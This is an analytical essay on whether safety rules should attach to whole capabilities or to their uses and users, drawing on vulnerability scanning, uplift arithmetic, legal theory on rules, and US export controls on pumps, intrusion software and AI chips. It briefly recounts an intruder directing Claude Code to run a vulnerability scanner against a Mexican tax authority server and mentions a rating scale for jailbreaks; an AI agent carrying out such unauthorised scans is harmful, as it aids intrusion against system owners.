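# Safety labels on whole capabilities, and risk that depends on use

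## What gets labelled: items, uses and users

A capability label is a single safety or risk rating for a whole item, model, tool or body of knowledge, whatever people use it for. Governments put such labels on chemicals, computer chips and software, and AI companies put them on their own models. But the risk usually depends on who uses the thing, for what, and under what conditions, as with vulnerability scanning, a routine job in computer security.

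A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider do something to a computer system that its owner never intended. A scanning program sends messages to a machine, records which services answer and which software versions they run, and compares the answers with known flaws to produce a list of weak points. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offers free scans to American public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure through its *Cyber Hygiene Services*. It checks an organisation's internet-facing addresses continuously, sends the owner a weekly report and adds an alert when it finds something urgent. CISA says participants typically cut their risk and exposure by 40% in the first year.

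Attackers do the same thing, often with the same programs. MITRE ATT&CK's *Active Scanning* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of intruders' methods, lists nineteen groups and campaigns that scanned for weaknesses. Three of the groups, APT41, Ember Bear and Winter Vivern, used Acunetix, a commercial scanner that companies buy to test their own websites. In a breach of Mexican government systems, the intruder told Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to run the open-source scanner Vulmap against a server at the federal tax authority.

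A defender who pointed Vulmap at that server would have got much the same list. The two scans would differ in whether the owner agreed to them and in what happens to the list afterwards, and neither can be determined from the scan itself. *Legal Issues*, a chapter in the manual for the widely used free scanner Nmap, notes that administrators who notice a scan rarely know what the person behind it wants.

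Courts have had to judge network scans by their context. In December 1999 Scott Moulton, a consultant who maintained a Georgia county's emergency telephone system, scanned the networks around it and reached a competitor's web server. He was arrested, but a federal court held in 2000 that the scan broke neither federal nor state computer crime law, and the criminal case later collapsed. A Finnish court convicted a 17-year-old of attempted intrusion for scanning a bank. In 2004 an Israeli judge acquitted Avi Mizrahi, who had scanned the Mossad's website, and thought that people who check websites without malice or damage deserve praise. These cases fell under three countries' laws, so comparing the verdicts does not isolate the effect of context. According to Nmap's manual, prosecutors and employers look at the whole event, so a scan alone may mean little, but one followed immediately by a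 break-in attempt leaves little doubt about its purpose.

Some legislators have tried to write the context of an act into the law. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* reported that in December 2025 Portugal exempted acts that help to find vulnerabilities from prosecution, on conditions that include no aim of economic gain and no violation of protected personal data. Britain is still debating such an exemption. The campaign group CyberUp holds that the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes unauthorised access a crime, unintentionally covers vulnerability research. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records an opposition spokesman, Ben Spencer, making that case to a parliamentary committee. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to ministers on cyber policy, told The Record that the government's own plan for a defence was "much narrower"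 than researchers had hoped.

### Capability, context, dual use and uplift

A capability is what a thing can do and how well it can do it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, adds "in specific conditions". This matters for AI because a language model with a scanner attached can do things that the model alone cannot. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, observe that the capabilities of AI systems come increasingly from the software around the model and the computing power that runs it. The definition does not include purpose, so finding flaws is the same capability whatever the user plans to do with them.

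Risk is a separate quantity, which the same glossary defines as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. A capability may put a limit on the severity, but the probability also depends on who has the capability and what they want.

Context means the facts about a use that change its risk: the user, the purpose, the authorisation, the setting, the scale and the safeguards. For penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system to test its defences, Anthropic reduces context to who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Those two facts are probably enough to judge the risk in most cases, but not all. Some older devices crash when scanned, so Nmap's manual recommends slower and lighter scans for fragile equipment. An authorised, well-meaning tester can still take down a hospital's network by scanning all of it at full speed on a working day.

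Dual use means that a thing can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. In export law the two purposes are usually civil and military, and in biology they are more often medicine and weapons. Anthropic treats every capability in computer security as dual use, including writing ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), but considers some of them far more useful to attackers than to defenders. The term therefore doesn't indicate how common each kind of use is or how much damage the harmful kind does.

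Uplift is the harm a person can do with a capability beyond what other available means already allow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it marginal risk and defines it as a counterfactual, the increase in risk over what existing models and other technologies already pose. It is a subtraction:

uplift = expected harm with the capability − expected harm without it

Researchers usually cannot measure harm directly, so they measure success at a task that leads towards it. They give one group of people access to an AI model and another group only ordinary tools, then compare the results. Suppose that 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with the model and 25 of 100 complete it without. The uplift on that task is five percentage points, and the 30 alone would be a misleading measure of the danger. Someone still has to decide how many points are too many. *Evaluating AI Providers'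 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the companies' published safety policies, criticises one company for setting its threshold at "material uplift" beyond public research and tools without giving a figure for "material".

The second term in the subtraction, what other tools can do, also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had tricked an AI model into finding the flaw that month, when (the example assumes) no other tool could, the uplift would have been large. The uplift from doing the same today would be zero, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell. A rating based on uplift therefore needs a date, and someone has to revise it as other tools improve.

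### Five points at which a rule can attach

A rule can be triggered by a fact about the item, the use, the user, the destination or the resulting harm. Controlled drug law attaches to the item, so a person who keeps heroin at home commits an offence whatever he plans to do with it. A speeding offence attaches to the use, since the car and the driver are both legal until the car exceeds the limit. A firearms licence attaches to the user, so the same shotgun is lawful for a licensed owner and unlawful for his unlicensed neighbour. An embargo attaches to the destination and can stop a shipment of ordinary spare parts because of the country it is going to. Liability for damage attaches to the harm, so a man who fells a tree onto his neighbour's roof must pay for the roof, but would owe nothing if the tree had fallen without damaging anything.

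Item-based controls depend on what a thing is, usually its place on a list or its technical performance. Use-based controls depend on what it is for or what someone does with it, and user-based controls depend on who receives or uses it. Export lawyers call the last two end-use and end-user controls.

The points differ in when anyone can know the relevant fact. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study for the state's governor, applies this to AI. A developer can estimate the computing power for a model before training begins, but no one can test the model until it exists or observe its effect on the public until its release. The same is true in older fields. A laboratory can measure the lead in a toy before any child touches it, and American law caps the lead in children's products at 100 parts per million, whoever buys them. No one can measure the damage from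 a falling tree until it has fallen. A liability rule may make people careful beforehand, but officials can apply it only after the damage is done.

Some proposals fit the five points only roughly. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the rules for the most advanced AI to cover large developers, identified by something like their yearly research spending, instead of particular models or uses. Like a firearms licence, such a rule applies to a person or firm, but here the firm makes the model and may never use it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* questions the usual ways of identifying firms, such as headcount, because small companies can build influential and risky models. It also discusses thresholds based on a model's impact, for instance its number of commercial users. The European Union's Digital Services Act sets a threshold of this kind for websites, applying closer scrutiny to platforms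 with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of what any single user does.

Hardly any real regime relies on one point alone. Firearms law licenses the owner, but it usually also bans some weapons and punishes certain uses of the rest. The British law on hacking tools, as Nmap's manual describes it, makes it an offence to supply a program in the belief that someone will probably use it for a computer crime. The law therefore covers the program as an item, but the outcome depends on the supplier's belief about its use. Even the Moulton ruling might have gone the other way if the competitor's server had crashed and its owner had been able to show the $5,000 of damage that the federal act required.

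American export control combines all but the last of the five points in one procedure. *Part 732*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, lists five facts that determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The last of these covers conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project. Of the ten general prohibitions that follow, the first three control products, based on a list of goods and a chart of countries. The other seven concern activities and, unless a rule provides otherwise, apply to everything covered by the regulations, listed or not. BIS warns exporters that even low-technology consumer goods may need a licence if they are going to an embargoed country, to a user of concern or into a forbidden use. Officials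 deciding on a licence for a listed item also weigh its user, destination and use, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Because a regime can mix item-based and use-based controls in this way, it is more useful to ask which factor mainly determines the decision than which type of regime it is. A rough test is to change one fact and keep the others fixed. For example, an exporter may want to send a listed chip to a country for which the chart shows that a licence is required. If a respectable buyer replaces a doubtful one, the exporter must still apply, because the item and destination determine whether a licence is required. The buyer affects only whether BIS grants it. A kettle, by contrast, can be exported freely to almost anyone, and only a fact about the buyer, the destination or the purpose can stop it.

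The same exercise works on California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in September 2024. It covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the legislature later added a minimum cost of $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the bill required developers of these models to file safety plans and take reasonable care against "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. They say it also let the attorney general seek money from developers whose failure of care led to such a harm. Developers therefore came under the bill because of a property of their models, but whether they had to pay depended on a harm.

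### Four kinds of thing

Export-controlled goods, dual-use knowledge, AI models and the tools of AI agents all raise the question of whether a rule should apply to the item, its use or its user. Goods such as chips and machine tools are physical, and an official can check a shipment's buyer and destination before it leaves.

Knowledge is harder to stop at a border than physical goods are, and people can read a published paper without declaring what they will use it for. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes scientific knowledge as commonly dual-use. It also reports that general-purpose AI can supply laboratory instructions and troubleshooting relevant to biological and chemical weapons, but that the added real-world risk is very uncertain because practical barriers to producing an effective weapon remain.

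A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can inspect requests, refuse some and ask users who they are. Once the company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run and alter a copy, and the company no longer sees how people use it.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little or no human oversight. Its tools are the programs and services it can operate, such as a web browser, a payment account or a scanner. In the Mexican breach, a person chose the target and an agent ran the scan with a free program that the tax authority's own staff could have downloaded.

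## How one label for many uses produces errors

If staff at Mexico's tax authority had scanned their own server with Vulmap, they would have harmed nobody. The intruder's scan did contribute to harm, though perhaps not much, because other free scanners find many of the same flaws. Anyone who wants to say how dangerous Vulmap is overall has to add up a great many scans, most of them harmless:

risk of a capability = sum over its uses of (how often the use occurs × uplift per use)

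Harm counts here only as uplift, meaning damage that would not have happened without the capability. Suppose people run a program 10,000 times a year, and ten of those runs lead to break-ins that each cost the victim $50,000. If five of the ten intruders would have got in with another tool, the program's risk is $250,000 a year, half of the $500,000 in total damage.

Most of this formula is decades old. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) describes a risk as a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. It distinguishes this from a hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard to anyone crossing it, but the risk is great in a rowing boat and small on a liner. By that distinction, a label based only on what an AI model can do rates a hazard rather than a risk.

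Such a list is usually turned into one number by multiplying each probability by its damage and adding up the results. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, gives this method but notes that the total does not show how much each scenario contributes. Kaplan and Garrick objected more strongly. They wrote that a single number "is not a big enough concept to communicate the idea of risk", and objected that the multiplication treats a rare disaster and a frequent small loss as equal.

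A capability label reflects the total harm a capability causes, or a rough guess at it, but not how that harm is spread across users. Two capabilities could each cause 1,000 units of harm a year. Each of the first one's 1,000 users does one unit of harm. Leaded petrol was roughly like this, since every driver who burned it polluted the air. The second also has 1,000 users, but one of them does all the harm. A ban makes sense for the first capability, but banning the second would take something useful from 999 harmless users to stop one. Both would get the same label, so an official who had only the label could not tell whether a ban made sense.

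Most AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, which is only the source of the risk, and don't rate even the total risk, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out. For each type of cyberattack, the paper proposes estimating how many attackers try it, how often each one tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. It makes these estimates first for attackers with little or no AI and then for attackers who have the model, and the difference is the uplift. Data on harm from AI is scarce, so many inputs are experts' guesses. The result can be no better than those guesses, but the method does estimate the risk of each scenario separately.

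When some uses of a capability are harmful and others are not, any single label gets some of them wrong. If officials label the program with the ten break-ins as dangerous and forbid it, their rule is over-inclusive because it also blocks 9,990 harmless runs. If they label it safe, the rule is under-inclusive because it allows the break-ins. Some rules make both errors. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes image-generator filters that might block any prompt containing "breast stroke" but allow a request for a horse lying in red liquid, which produces a gory picture.

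### 990 defenders and 10 attackers

An invented example shows what these errors cost. A company has built a model that finds flaws in software, and 1,000 people want to use it. Of these, 990 are defenders, and each gains 1 unit of benefit from access. The other ten are attackers, and each does H units of harm that he could not have done otherwise. The company has three options:

- Open access lets everyone in and yields 990 − 10H.
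- Screening admits 90% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers, and yields 891 − 0.5H.
- A ban lets nobody in and yields 0.

Open access and screening are equally good when 990 − 10H = 891 − 0.5H, which makes H about 10.4. Below that, open access is better because turning away 99 defenders loses more benefit than the harm prevented by blocking 9.5 attackers. Screening and a ban are equally good when 0.5H = 891, which makes H 1,782. Above that, a ban is better because the attackers who get through screening, 0.5 on average, do more harm than 891 defenders do good.

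| Harm per attacker (H) | Open access | Screening | Ban | Best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 940 | 888.5 | 0 | Open access |
| 50 | 490 | 866 | 0 | Screening |
| 1,000 | −9,010 | 391 | 0 | Screening |
| 2,000 | −19,010 | −109 | 0 | Ban |

A label that can only read "safe" or "dangerous" excludes screening as an option. The company then compares the value of open access, 990 − 10H, with the value of a ban, 0, and a ban is better once H exceeds 99. At H = 100, a ban beats open access by 10 units, but screening would have yielded 841. So for any H between 99 and 1,782, a company can be right that the model is too dangerous to give to everyone and still be wrong to ban it.

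Anderljung and Hazell propose a similar calculation, the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which multiplies two ratios. The first is the total harm of the misuses divided by the total value of the legitimate uses, which here is 10H/990, or H/99. The second is the share of misuse a restriction blocks divided by the share of legitimate use it blocks. This ratio is 9.5 for screening, which blocks 95% of attackers and 10% of defenders, and 1 for a ban, which blocks everyone. The product passes 1 at H = 10.4 for screening and at H = 99 for a ban, the same points at which each becomes better than open access.

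The product is less useful for choosing between two restrictions. At H = 2,000 it is about 192 for screening and 20 for a ban, although the ban is better by 109 units. A ratio is higher when a restriction spares the defenders, but it does not measure how much harm remains.

Even this fairly accurate screening mostly turns away harmless people, because defenders far outnumber attackers. It rejects 99 defenders and, on average, 9.5 attackers, so about 91% of the people it rejects are defenders.

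These figures apply only if no attacker can get around the ban. If some attackers can steal the model, a ban still denies defenders all of its benefits but no longer prevents all of the harm. If 1% of attackers get around the ban, it yields −0.1H and beats screening only when H is above about 2,228. If 5% do, the ban stops no more attackers than screening does and is never the better choice.

The result in this example depends just as much on the quality of the screening. Forged credentials would let more than 5% of attackers through, and if 20% got in, a ban would be the best option once H reached about 446. Some real detectors are much worse. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI tool that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. The tool had a different job, but a screen for attackers with the same error rates would be the best option only when H was between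 about 34 and 122.

The calculation also uses an average of half a successful attacker, although the actual number must be whole. If each of the ten attackers has an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. At H = 1,500, screening yields 141 on average, but about 40% of the time it results in a net loss of roughly 600 or more. Kaplan and Garrick saw this problem with single numbers. A company that could not absorb such a loss, or could not withdraw the model after release, might reasonably choose a ban at an H well below 1,782.

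Finally, screening in the example takes no resources, and every defender gets the same benefit. If the 99 rejected defenders included the people who maintain a power grid's software, the lost benefit would be far greater than 99 units.

### How a label goes out of date

A label can become wrong when the mix of users changes. At H = 500, screening yields 641 and is the best option. Suppose criminals then hear about the model, and a year later the 1,000 applicants are 900 defenders and 100 attackers. Screening now yields 810 − 2,500 = −1,690, so the company should ban the model, even though its test scores haven't changed. Conversely, if the attackers move to another tool, a ban that once made sense shuts out only defenders.

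The alternatives can also improve, as they have for finding Log4Shell. Anthropic uses this example in a draft scale that rates jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets a 0, however easy it is to find or use. Anthropic stresses that the model does the same thing in 2021 and today, and that the rating falls only because existing tools have improved. In the example with the defenders, H has dropped to zero, so a ban no longer prevents any harm. The ban also hinders the defenders less than it used to, because they can use the better scanners too.

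A label can also become too lenient. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and available. But this comparison at release does not show how much harm the model may do later, because other people can train it further and weaken its safeguards. The framework therefore recommends explicit triggers for a new evaluation. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continually, defines risk as the expected harm over a specified period, so it is at least clear when an estimate has expired.

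Counting only uplift also has a weakness, because the result depends on what the rater compares the model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Suppose five models come out in turn and each adds 10 units of harm a year. The fifth adds only 10 units relative to the fourth and may look acceptable, but the five together add 50 units relative to 2023. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and finds that developers use "marginal" for several comparisons, including with their own previous model and with competitors' models.

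Some companies have adopted the more lenient comparison in policies that let them lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that if companies also counted the models they expect from competitors, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. Uplift over current alternatives is the right measure for deciding whether restricting one model would prevent anything, but deciding whether AI as a whole has become too dangerous requires a fixed baseline.

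### Why rules are crude

Legal theorists have long studied the same problem in rules, which use a fact that officials can check in place of what they care about. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen. Legislators want responsible drivers, but some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and plenty of older people drive badly. Similarly, a "No dogs allowed" sign keeps a well-behaved guide dog out of a restaurant but does not prohibit bears. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose, which Schauer calls its background justification, and under-inclusive when it misses cases within that purpose. Schauer adds that both errors are more likely in larger categories. A capability label is about as large a category as a regulator can choose, since it covers everything anyone does with the item.

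A restaurant owner could treat the sign as a rule of thumb and let the guide dog in. In Schauer's terms, the sign would then hardly be a rule, because he reserves the word for "entrenched" generalisations, which officials follow even where they produce the wrong result. On this view, having rules inevitably leads to some wrong results, and better drafting can reduce them but not eliminate them.

Schauer accepts such errors because officials who are free to make exceptions also make mistakes. In one of his cases, the law lets a police officer listen in on a suspect without a court order only in certain emergencies. An officer may sometimes be right that breaking this rule would prevent a serious crime. But if officers could decide that for themselves, some would listen in when they should not. So Schauer compares the expected harm from the rule's own errors, which he calculates as "the product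 of frequency and harm", with the expected harm from the errors people would make while trying to correct them. The same comparison applies to the example with the 990 defenders. A ban wrongly excludes all of them, while screening wrongly excludes some and occasionally admits an attacker.

One harmless user blocked by a label is therefore weak evidence against the label. In a review of Schauer's book on rules, DeCew explains that Schauer does not regard over- and under-inclusive rules as defective. A counterexample only raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it. To answer that, a critic has to say how many such users there are, what they lose, and what would go wrong in trying to let them through.

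It is easier to repair a rule that covers too much than one that covers too little. Schauer suggests, with some reservations, that an official claims less authority by admitting a guide dog despite a "no dogs" sign than by using the sign to throw out a bear. Similarly, an agency with a list of dangerous goods can license a harmless use of a listed item without much controversy. But to stop a harmful use of an unlisted item, it has to extend the rule to people who had no warning that it applied to them.

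### When a crude rule is cheaper

Schauer also contrasts an officer who tickets anyone driving above 55 miles an hour with one whose only instruction is to "ensure safe driving". Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the open instruction a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyses the choice between them in economic terms. He distinguishes them by timing, since legislators decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard required afterwards.

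A rule costs more to write, because somebody has to find out in advance which speeds are dangerous. A standard costs more to use, because drivers, officers and judges have to work out the answer in each case. Kaplow concludes that the more often a law will apply, the stronger the case for a rule. For example, if a rule costs $100,000 to write and $10 to apply to each case, and a standard costs $10,000 to write and $100 to apply, the rule is cheaper once there are more than 1,000 cases.

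A crude rule also leads to more mistakes, and the comparison with a standard has to include their cost. If mistakes cost $50 more per case under the rule than under the standard, the rule becomes cheaper only after 2,250 cases. If they cost at least $90 more, it never does. A crude rule therefore suits cases that are numerous and much alike, or cases in which a mistake does little damage. A single label on a capability with many different uses often covers numerous cases that are not much alike.

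Kaplow separates the question of how detailed a law should be from whether its content is fixed in advance. A speed limit can vary with the road, the weather and the type of vehicle and still be a rule, because legislators have fixed it in advance. It will also catch fewer safe drivers than one limit for every road would. A regulator who dislikes a crude label can therefore write a longer rule that says which uses and users it covers, instead of judging every case individually, though people will have to spend more time reading it.

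Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act on a rule than on a standard whose meaning a court will settle later, provided they can easily find out what the rule requires. A driver can read the speed limit on a sign, but has to guess what speed a judge would consider safe.

### How people adapt to a label

People who want to avoid a rule can also see which sign it relies on. England began to tax houses by their number of windows in 1696, and Parliament did not repeal the tax until 1851. Windows were easy to count, and a speaker in an 1850 parliamentary debate, quoted in the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *The Window Tax*, explained that they had served only as an index of what the house was worth. *The Window Tax*, a journal article by the economists Oates and Schwab, describes how owners boarded up windows and builders put up houses with very few. An owner who boarded up a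 window cut his tax bill without becoming much poorer, so the number of windows became a worse guide to wealth because the government was using it as one. The people inside also lost light and air, and their loss brought in no revenue.

Sharp thresholds produce more precise avoidance. New York taxes home sales of $1 million or more, and the tax is $10,000 on a $1 million sale but nothing on a sale one dollar lower. Sales cluster just below the threshold, and the same pattern appeared in New Jersey as soon as it introduced a similar tax. Manufacturers can also design products to fall just below a threshold, as chip makers did with American export limits. A product that reaches 99% of a performance threshold can do nearly everything a restricted one can, but it is labeled harmless.

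A threshold that is accurate when it takes effect can therefore become less accurate as manufacturers redesign products to fall below it. Officials can lower the threshold, but then it catches more of the ordinary products that had always been below it. Rules that depend on a buyer's purpose avoid this problem, because nobody can escape them by redesigning a product, but they encourage people to lie about the purpose.

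Anderljung and Hazell see a reason to keep some rules vague. If a rule and the means of detecting a breach are too precise, people can stay just within the rule and still do harm, much as drivers who know where the speed cameras are slow down only there. This is in tension with Kaplow's argument for laws that people can look up in advance, because vagueness also leaves honest users unsure of what they may do. Clarity probably matters more where most people close to breaking a rule are honest, and vagueness where most are trying to get around it. Tax authorities use some of both, publishing the rates but saying little about how they find fraud.

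## Export controls: lists of goods and rules on end use

American export law also combines published limits with rules that leave room for judgement. The entries on BIS's Commerce Control List give measurements an engineer can check, but BIS's rules on end use depend on what a seller knows about a buyer's plans. Large vacuum pumps are a good example for both, because factories use them to coat lenses and window glass, and some methods of enriching uranium also require them.

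### A vacuum pump goes abroad

Suppose an American company has built a pump with an inlet 400 millimetres wide and found a foreign buyer. The company first checks whether the regulations apply. They cover nearly all physical goods leaving the country, but BIS excludes most publicly available software and technology. The regulations therefore probably don't cover Vulmap, the free scanner in the Mexican breach, but they do cover a commercial scanner with the same functions.

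The company then looks for the pump on the list. Entry 2B231 covers vacuum pumps that have an inlet of at least 380 millimetres, can move 15 cubic metres of gas a second and can reach a pressure below 13 millipascals. In the code, the first 2 stands for materials processing, the B for production equipment and the second 2 for the reason for the control, nuclear proliferation. The company classifies the pump itself. It can ask BIS, which must answer, but a wrong classification does not excuse an unlicensed export. A pump with a 370-millimetre inlet would fall outside the entry. If no other entry covered it, it would be classified as EAR99, the category for goods that are subject to the regulations but are not on the list.

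A listed item does not always need a licence. BIS requires one when the Country Chart, a table of countries and reasons for control, marks the item's reason for control for the destination. In the nuclear column, the chart has an X for Pakistan and none for Germany. The seller therefore needs a licence or an applicable exception to ship the pump to a lens maker in Karachi, but can ship it to one in Jena at once. At this stage, the rules do not consider what either buyer will do with the pump.

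The exporter next checks the buyer's name against the Entity List, which covers foreign companies, institutes and people whose activities the government considers contrary to American security or foreign policy. Each entry specifies what needs a licence, and for most entries this is everything subject to the regulations, including EAR99 goods. If the Jena firm were on the list, even the smaller pump would need a licence.

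Finally, catch-all controls restrict exports by end use. BIS requires a licence to export any item subject to the regulations for use in defined nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons activities. For military uses, the control covers all such items in Russia and Belarus, but only those on a supplementary list in China and four other countries. Under this rule, exporting an ordinary desk lamp for an army barracks would require a licence if the barracks were in Russia, but not if they were in China.

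### What a seller has to know

Most end-use rules apply to a seller who has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. BIS counts awareness of "a high probability" as knowledge, and infers this awareness when a seller consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. Compliance & Enforcement, a blog at New York University, describes this as equivalent to actual knowledge. Suppose the Jena firm turns out to have no coating plant, declines free installation and wants delivery to a freight company's warehouse. A seller who notices all this and asks no questions cannot later claim not to have known about the forbidden use.

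BIS's *Revised ‘‘Knowledge’’ Definition, Revision of ‘‘Red Flags’’ Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing "high probability" in the definition of knowledge with "more likely than not" and judging sellers by what a reasonable person would have known. Under that wording, a seller who put the chance of a forbidden use at 60% would clearly have had knowledge. The present definition still uses "high probability", so the same seller could argue that 60% is not high enough.

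Either wording sets a threshold for the probability of harm without accounting for its size. Suppose the seller thinks there is a 10% chance that the pump will end up in a weapons programme. Hardly anyone would call that a high probability, but if the resulting harm would be $1 billion, the expected harm from selling one pump is $100 million. Sellers also see only their own orders, and an intelligence agency may know facts about a buyer that it won't publish.

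BIS can deal with such cases by sending a company an "is-informed" letter. The letter requires a licence for certain exports because of an unacceptable risk that they will go to a forbidden use or user. Once notified, the company needs a licence whatever it thinks of the buyer. Officials can also give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. Shipments already on their way must stop until BIS grants a licence.

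Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, has received several of these letters. In August 2022 the government told it that its A100 and H100 chips needed a licence for China and Russia, effective immediately, because of the risk of military use. Nvidia told investors that the requirement could affect about $400 million of expected sales to China that quarter. BIS issued general rules in October. In May 2025 it wrote to the leading makers of chip design software to require licences for sales to China, and it withdrew those requirements about five weeks later, during trade talks.

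A letter is fast and narrow, which suits a risk that officials have only just discovered. But it binds only the company that receives it. A competitor with a similar product may keep selling, and outsiders usually learn of the letter only if the recipient has to inform shareholders. Companies also lose the advance notice that a published rule provides.

### Intrusion software

The pump's entry works fairly well because few people need an inlet that wide. Software for breaking into computers was harder to list. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, then a group of 41 states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, added an entry related to "intrusion software". Its members wanted to control the trade in spying programs, which European companies had sold to governments that used them against dissidents.

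BIS still uses the resulting definition. Intrusion software is software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also extract data, alter data, or change how a program runs to make it execute outside instructions. The definition excludes debuggers, copy-protection software and programs that owners install to track their devices. It does not mention the software's purpose or the device owner's consent, so an exploit can meet it whether a security tester or the secret police use it.

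The entry covered systems and programs specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. The drafters left out intrusion software itself; controlling it would have made any traveller with an infected phone an exporter. Security researchers objected mostly to the control on technology.

In May 2015 BIS proposed to apply the entry by requiring a licence for every destination except Canada. It also planned a policy of presumptive denial for products that included or supported "zero-day" exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the software's maker. But a researcher who reports such a flaw often has to explain how to get past the program's defences, and frequently sends working code as proof. That explanation closely resembles technology for developing intrusion software. Google told BIS that the proposal would require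 it to seek thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. American law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so an engineer might have needed a licence to discuss a bug with a foreign colleague in the same office.

BIS received more than 250 comments, most of them critical, and never adopted the proposal. The United States instead renegotiated the controls with its Wassenaar partners. In December 2017 they exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyber incident. They also replaced "operation" with the narrower "command and control", and excluded software limited to delivering updates with the system owner's permission.

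BIS issued the American version in October 2021, and it took effect the following March. BIS added the items to its control list but created License Exception ACE, for "authorized cybersecurity exports", which lets exporters send most of them to most places without a licence. The exception excludes the most heavily embargoed countries and restricts sales to many governments. It is narrower for private buyers in countries such as China and Russia, but still covers vulnerability disclosure and incident response. An exporter may not use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the item on a computer system without the owner's authorisation, which is also what distinguishes an intruder's scan with Vulmap from a defender's.

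ACE requires quite fine distinctions between users. Under it, BIS classes some foreign government bodies as "less sensitive", including public libraries, post offices, weather services and departments of pilgrimage, but not national research laboratories or telecommunications agencies.

More than eight years passed between the Wassenaar entry and the exception, ACE. Researchers argued that the 2015 version covered too much, and their case was strong enough that the government abandoned it. It is much less certain that the later version stops the sale of spying tools, because exporters decide for themselves whether ACE applies, and a dishonest exporter will decide that it does.

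### Performance limits for chips

For advanced chips BIS went back to measurements. Its main one is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter numbers. Nvidia's H200 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

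The first limits, in October 2022, covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and met both tests. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a link speed of 400 gigabytes a second. A year later BIS dropped the link test and added one based on performance per square millimetre of chip, with a lower class of controls that began at a TPP of 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368.

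The H20 was much weaker than the H100 at training AI models, but it had faster memory, which matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its users. The published limits did not include memory speed. In April 2025 the government addressed this gap by sending Nvidia another is-informed letter, covering the H20 and any chip with equal memory or link speed. Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion.

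The United States then loosened its controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, to approved customers in China. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls within both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for data centres do not. A chip's sales to China, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of its American sales, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they are exported.

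BIS can check those two conditions at home, but checking what a Chinese buyer does with the chips is much harder. American officials arrange visits to Chinese buyers through China's commerce ministry, which can delay or refuse them. Even a completed visit confirms only that the chips are in the building on that day. An inspector can see that a vacuum pump is coating lenses, but a rack of H200s looks the same whether it is recommending shoes or training a model for the army, and the tenant can change the job overnight. BIS therefore relies largely on the buyer's word that it is meeting a licence condition on use in China.

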